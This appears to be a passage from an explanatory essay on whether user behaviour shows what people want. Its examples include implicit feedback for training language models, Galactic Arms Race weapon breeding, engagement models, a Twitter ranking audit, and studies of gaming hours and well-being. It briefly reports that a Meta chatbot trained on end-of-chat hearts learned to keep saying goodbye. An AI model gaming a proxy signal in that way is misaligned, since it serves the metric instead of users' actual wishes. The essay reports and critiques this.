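Attention signals also vary in quality. Chai's regenerate button let users reject a particular reply without ending the chat, and training on its use increased return visits more than training on whether users kept chatting.

### Getting more from each response

Pressing Tab accepts a suggestion but doesn't show what was good about it. Several projects from 2026 try to get more information from what users already do.

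*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up messages. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO, then has to repeat the instruction. The method has the model reassess its original answer in light of the complaint. If the model first gave a word a probability of 0.2 and gives it 0.02 after seeing the follow-up, the training signal for that word is

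ln(0.02 ÷ 0.2) = −2.3,

which makes the word less likely next time. A word whose probability rises gets a positive signal. The model can therefore learn which parts of an answer to change, even though the user never rated it.

This works only if the follow-up is a correction. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which also learns from users' interventions, assumes that these interventions raise satisfaction with the next response on average. It acknowledges that a follow-up may just move on to the next step of the task, that the model may misunderstand the follow-up, and that the user's goals may change.

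Other signals don't require the user to type anything. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used webcams to estimate where they looked as they read chatbot answers to 1,336 questions. Adding this information raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting their preferences from 55% to 64%. The model was still wrong 36% of the time, and ordinary users may be less willing than paid workers to have their eyes tracked.

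## Does use show what people want?

Richer records of behavior are useful only if behavior shows what people want. Hastings and colleagues made the boldest case that it does. A player may sometimes pick a pretty gun over a more powerful one, though many designers assume that players ultimately care about how well a weapon works. Galactic Arms Race breeds new weapons from the ones players fire, so its designers don't have to decide whether looks or power matters more. Hastings and colleagues concluded that their method could get around "tricky philosophical design questions" that designers find hard to answer directly.

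Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference. It has an obvious attraction, because the alternative is for a designer to guess and for everyone to live with the guess. But it works only if five things are true:

- Players had real alternatives to the guns they fired.
- They fired a gun because they liked it, and not for advantage, out of habit or to earn a reward.
- A gun's offspring inherit the quality that made players fire it.
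- The game did not itself create the taste that it went on to serve.
- Players would stand by the liking if they thought about it.

### Choosing from what is there

Use shows only that a player prefers an item to the available alternatives. A Galactic Arms Race player with three dull guns still has to fire one of them, and that gun gains fitness as fast as a favorite would. The reviewer who stopped switching guns and soon lost interest in the game probably had only dull guns to choose from.

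A defender of selection by use can reply that breeding needs only a comparison. Even if a player finds all three of their guns dull, the least dull is still the right one to breed from, and the options should improve because the game keeps adding random guns and guns from the designers' pool. Ratings have the same limitation, since players can't rate a gun they have never seen.

This is a good reason to pick parents by use, but not to treat use as a measure of how satisfied players are. A player who dislikes all three guns can give each the lowest rating, but shot counts can't show that the player dislikes them all.

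### Liking, winning and habit

People also use things they don't especially like. Players in Pantaleev's tests used health-draining abilities because those abilities won battles, and the collection chart in Petalz gave players a reason to breed ugly flowers.

Wanting to win is a preference too, so a game that breeds winning guns is arguably giving players what they want. That argument is fair if the designers only want to know which guns people will fire. But shot counts don't show whether players care about looks, because a gun gains the same fitness whether players fire it for its looks or its usefulness. The designers could test this in Galactic Arms Race, where color has no effect on combat. They could take players who own similar guns, recolor the guns for a random half, and compare how often each half fires them.

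Money might seem a better guide, because people don't usually pay for things they don't want. But according to Dolan (2026), in *Free-to-play video games carry heavy financial costs for a vulnerable minority*, a study found that 10% of adolescent gamers made over 60% of in-game purchases. These heavy spenders were significantly more likely to show symptoms of gaming and gambling disorders, whatever their family's wealth. If a game bred its items from purchases, each of them would count for more than 13 times as much as the average player in the other 90%:

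(60 ÷ 10) ÷ (40 ÷ 90) = 13.5.

Some heavy spenders may be fans, and a symptom doesn't prove that someone regrets a purchase. A game can limit each player's influence, as Galactic Arms Race did by capping fitness. A cap would stop a few compulsive buyers from steering the search, though it wouldn't show which purchases were compulsive.

### Passing on the right quality

Even if players fire a gun because they love its wide spray, its mutated offspring may keep its yellow color but lose the spray. The game would then supply more yellow guns without the feature players liked.

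Repeated selection is the answer to this. Hastings and colleagues report that the difference between one generation and the next is often small. Suppose each mutation has a 10% chance of spoiling the spray. A line that nobody selects keeps it for 16 generations, the average on the public server, with a probability of only

0.9¹⁶ = 19%.

If players refuse the spoiled guns, the surviving lines keep the spray, because every new gun has to win its owner over again.

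The reply fails when something other than the item causes the behavior. Meta's users gave hearts at the end of a chat, so training on hearts produced a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. More rounds of the same training would not have corrected this, because people would still have given hearts as they left.

### Tastes that the system helps to form

A system that supplies most of what people see may influence what they come to like. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that people are more likely to follow accounts that a ranking algorithm has already shown them. Over time, the accounts a person follows partly reflect the algorithm. Writers who learn what the algorithm promotes may also produce more of it. Something similar could happen on a Galactic Arms Race server where most new guns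 descend from a few popular ones.

But something always shapes people's tastes. Players of a game with a hundred handmade guns also learn to like certain guns, and people are often glad to have acquired a taste. The influence may also be weaker than critics fear. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility toward political opponents. However, those experiments could not detect effects that come from changing what people post.

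If a system changes someone's taste, the important question is whether they are glad it did, which is also the hardest thing to learn from their behavior.

### Wanting to stop and carrying on

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips and wants a refill or hopes the host will move the bowl out of reach.

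Their mathematical model divides a person into an impulsive side and a thoughtful side that plans ahead. The person goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v, the value of an average item to the thoughtful side while it still wants more
- W, the value of what the person could be doing instead
- q, the chance after each item that the thoughtful side still wants more, which the paper calls span
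- p, the chance that an item makes the impulsive side go straight on to the next one, which the paper calls moreishness

The thoughtful side wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average. Any further items are worth nothing to it, but the person keeps going for as long as the impulse lasts. This adds p ÷ (1 − p) items, and each costs the person W in lost time. The average length of a session is therefore

1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p),

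and the average net benefit is

(v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the person stays away altogether.

Suppose two puzzle games are played in short rounds. In both, a round is worth 2, the alternative is worth 1, and the player has an 80% chance of wanting another round. They differ only in moreishness, which is 0.2 in one game and 0.75 in the other, perhaps because the second game ends most rounds with a near miss.

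| | Less moreish game | More moreish game |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds the player wants | 5 | 5 |
| Extra rounds played on impulse | 0.25 | 3 |
| Total rounds | 5.25 | 8 |
| Benefit from the wanted rounds | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of the extra rounds | 0.25 | 3 |
| Net benefit | 4.75 | 2 |

Players stay 52% longer in the more moreish game but benefit less than half as much. A studio that sees only session length would copy that game. If it then kept raising moreishness, sessions would keep getting longer, and so its data would keep looking better, until they averaged 10 rounds, at p = 5/6. At that point the net benefit is zero, and players quit if moreishness rises any further.

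Moreishness isn't always bad, because whatever makes a round hard to stop may also make it more fun. Suppose each round is worth 2 + p, where p is its moreishness. The net benefit then rises from 5 when p is 0 to about 6.5 when p is 0.55 and sessions last about 6 rounds. Up to that point, longer sessions mean happier players. Beyond it, the benefit falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.90 and sessions last between 14 and 15 rounds.

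Engagement can also mislead when viewers don't act on impulse. If the time each video takes is worth 1 to the viewer, a series of ten instructional videos worth 1.2 each has a net benefit of 10 × (1.2 − 1) = 2. Two videos worth 3 each would have a net benefit of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 in a fifth of the time.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is nearly as good as maximizing benefit if no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. Their result concerns session length, so it doesn't apply directly to Galactic Arms Race, where players choose among guns within a session. But their model suggests why firing a gun may be a safer signal of what players want than playing time. Choosing one gun over another doesn't lengthen the session, whereas playing time includes every round played on impulse.

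The model assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the person's real ones. But someone who plans to stop after five rounds and plays eight may have been right, in the moment, that the last three were fun. People's considered plans can also reflect guilt, or an idea of what a serious person ought to enjoy. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they also simplify by treating users as unchanging, although habits may play a major part in overuse. A model also can't show how often real content is more like chips than salad, so somebody has to ask people.

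### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance.

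Participants preferred the algorithm's tweets to the chronological ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The algorithm was evidently much better at holding people's attention than at finding tweets they said they wanted.

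The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. This is consistent with people engaging with angry posts on impulse even though, on reflection, they would rather not see more of them. It could also mean that people find some political news unpleasant but think they should read it, in which case their answers would understate how much they value it.

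The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in an earlier national survey, and rating some 20 tweets one at a time is unlike scrolling through a feed. Still, the study is close to a test that Hastings and colleagues proposed for Galactic Arms Race but never reported running, in which players would rate guns from different sources. A similar audit of a game might find that use matches players' stated preferences more closely, since guns in a game are unlikely to provoke political anger, but the evidence from Twitter gives designers reason not to assume this.

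### Hours played and well-being

Researchers who study games have more often compared playing time with people's general well-being. Their results don't suggest that long hours usually do harm. In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021), people who spent more time playing either of two popular games felt slightly better. The study used the publishers' records of playing time, which matters because people are poor at estimating how long they play.

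*Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) followed 38,935 players of seven games for six weeks and surveyed them up to three times. It tested whether players who played more than usual in one two-week period felt better or worse in the next. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) used up to a year of records for 703 American adults who played on the Nintendo Switch, and compared their recent playing time with their answers to one survey.

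| Study | Measure and scale | Change with one more hour a day | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuorre and colleagues | Positive minus negative feelings, 13 points | +0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Vuorre and colleagues | Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.09 |
| Ballou and colleagues | Life satisfaction, 1 to 5 | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.05 |
| Ballou and colleagues | Current mood, 1 to 5 | +0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
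| Ballou and colleagues | Depressive symptoms, 1 to 5 | −0.06 | −0.19 to 0.07 |
| Ballou and colleagues | General mental well-being, 1 to 5 | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |

The margins are 95% intervals for Vuorre and colleagues and 99% intervals for the Nintendo study, and all include zero. Vuorre and colleagues estimate that the average player would have to play about ten more hours a day to notice any difference in how they felt.

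The Nintendo study was too small to rule out a meaningful effect, and its participants averaged only 1.4 hours a week on the games it covered. In the larger study, no more than 3% of the invited players of any game took part, and those who dropped out had been less satisfied with their lives. But an Xbox study had a similar result. Ballou, Sewall and colleagues (2023), in *Registered report evidence suggests no relationship between objectively tracked video game playtime*, followed 414 players for 12 weeks and found no link large enough to matter in practice.

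Some evidence even suggests that playing games benefits people. Shops in Japan sold scarce consoles by lottery, so researchers could treat winning as a natural experiment. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*, which draws on 97,602 survey responses, reports that owning a console reduced distress and raised life satisfaction by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. This shows the benefit of being able to play during a pandemic, not the benefit of each additional hour. Neuroscience News' *Video Games Can Boost Mood in Just 15 Minutes* describes another study, in which players' mood improved slightly over a session of a game about cleaning with a pressure washer.

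People's reasons for playing seem to matter more than how long they play. In the study by Vuorre and colleagues, a one-point rise in intrinsic motivation (playing because one wants to) predicted a 0.18-point rise in life satisfaction. A one-point rise in extrinsic motivation, such as feeling pressure to play, predicted a 0.11-point fall, though the margin of error includes zero. Similarly, *New study finds gaming doesn’t rot your brain, but compulsive habits can* (Vivek, 2026) reports that among 3,854 adolescents, symptoms of compulsive gaming went with lower scores on cognitive tests, while longer playing time went with slightly higher scores on several of them.

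Given these findings, a platform that gets people to play for another half hour probably hasn't made the average player unhappy. But if hours have almost no relationship with well-being, a company can't use a rise in hours as evidence that it has improved anyone's life either. The studies measured hours that people chose under ordinary conditions. None of them isolated the hours that a studio gains by making a game harder to stop, which are the hours of concern in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

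General well-being is also a demanding standard. A person can love a film without being measurably more satisfied with life two weeks later, so playing time might still track enjoyment. *All BANG, little buck* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It uses *Open Play* (Przybylski, Ballou and Foldes, 2026), a dataset that includes 30 days of diaries from 555 American players and records of their play on Xbox, Nintendo Switch and Steam. The paper found only weak links between people's gaming and how far their psychological needs were being met, such as the needs to feel free, capable and close to others. Those needs aren't the same as enjoyment, but the result gives little support for using hours played to measure satisfaction.

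### Asking people, and why that can mislead too

A company that doubts its behavioral data can collect other signals. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing their answers with the logs. Players of both puzzle games would say five rounds, while the logs would show 5.25 for one and 8 for the other. The company can also insert a break, which gives a player's thoughtful side a chance to take over. If many people leave as soon as the break appears, the game was probably holding them by impulse. Return visits are another signal. If sessions get longer while fewer people come back, the content is probably becoming more moreish and less rewarding. In Chai's tests, the signal that produced the longest chats gave the smallest gain in returning users.

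A survey would reveal the problem, however, only if the studio compared the two games' average scores. Comparing satisfaction after long and short sessions of the more moreish puzzle game would miss it, because the players who stay longest tend to be those who wanted to play for longest, so they would be more satisfied. By the model's formulas, that game's players average a net benefit of 1 after a single round and 3.7 after 16.

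Surveys also produce far less data than logs do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.06 standard deviations in the Twitter audit, a company comparing two versions of a feed would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.06² ≈ 4,400

independent ratings of each version. A platform with millions of users can manage that. It could not get thousands of ratings for each of the 379,081 guns that the Galactic Arms Race server generated, so asking people can check a behavioral signal but can't replace it in a search of that size. Some researchers combine the two. Milli and colleagues describe a method that counts engagement only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want.

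A stronger reply in defense of use is that stated preferences are biased too. Milli and colleagues ranked about 20 tweets for each participant by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because participants' answers led to fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

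Asking people doesn't necessarily cause this. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without leaning further toward the reader's own side. They also had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote. But the tie-breaking rule reflected the researchers' idea of a better feed and wasn't based on the participants' clicks or answers.

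People also report their own behavior inaccurately. Ballou and colleagues mention a study of Animal Crossing in which each additional hour of logged play predicted only about 30 more minutes of reported play. In EverQuest 2, players' estimates correlated with the logs at only 0.37. A survey that asks people how much of their play they regret should therefore take the amount of play from the logs.

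Players' judgments of value may be more informative, but they have a similar weakness. The Nintendo study asked players whether gaming supported or interfered with five parts of their lives, including work, social life and daily routines. Each additional point on this seven-point scale was associated with well-being about 0.24 points higher, a much stronger relationship than any the researchers found for hours played. They warn that the direction of cause and effect is unclear, since people who already feel low may blame their games. The scale was also new and untested.

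Use and ratings tend to go wrong in different ways, because impulse and convenience distort what people do, while guilt, loyalty and poor memory distort what they say. A designer can therefore be more confident when the two agree than when relying on either alone. If they disagree, as they did over political tweets, the designer has to decide which to trust, the kind of decision Hastings and colleagues had hoped selection by use would spare designers.

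### A network without likes

Stanley, who helped create both Galactic Arms Race and Petalz, later co-founded Maven, a social network that discarded most of the usual signals. It had no likes, and its users followed topics instead of people. ETCentric's *New Social Network Maven Favors Serendipity Over Followers* quotes the network's slogan, "Follow interests, not influencers", and says the founders wanted to get away from popularity contests.

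They also objected to engagement optimization. According to Best of AI's *How Maven’s AI-run ‘serendipity network’ can make social media interesting again* (2024), other networks maximize engagement to earn advertising revenue, whereas Maven aimed for chance discoveries and hoped to reduce sensational and hostile posts. The idea resembles Picbreeder, where people found a car while breeding something else. Maven's chief technology officer, Jimmy Secretan, was the lead author of the Picbreeder paper.

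Maven still had to decide which posts to show each user. ZDNET's *Anxiety-free social media?* explains that an AI system read each post, labeled its topics and showed it to people who had expressed interest in them. The network therefore drew on what its users did, but it did not count approval, so a post could not spread just because many people had already reacted to it.

Maven opened quietly in January 2024 and launched publicly in May. Twitter co-founder Ev Williams and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman were among its backers. Stanley stepped down three months after the public launch. Best of AI's *Newly launched social network Maven loses its co-founders* attributes his departure to slower growth than investors wanted. Another co-founder, Blas Moros, also left, and the company had only a few months of money left.

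Slow growth doesn't show that Maven served its users badly. New networks lack the friends and years of posts that keep people on old ones, and few succeed. Dropping likes may have made growth harder, since notifications of likes help bring people back. Maven's founders could stop choosing posts by engagement, but their investors still judged the network by how many people used it.
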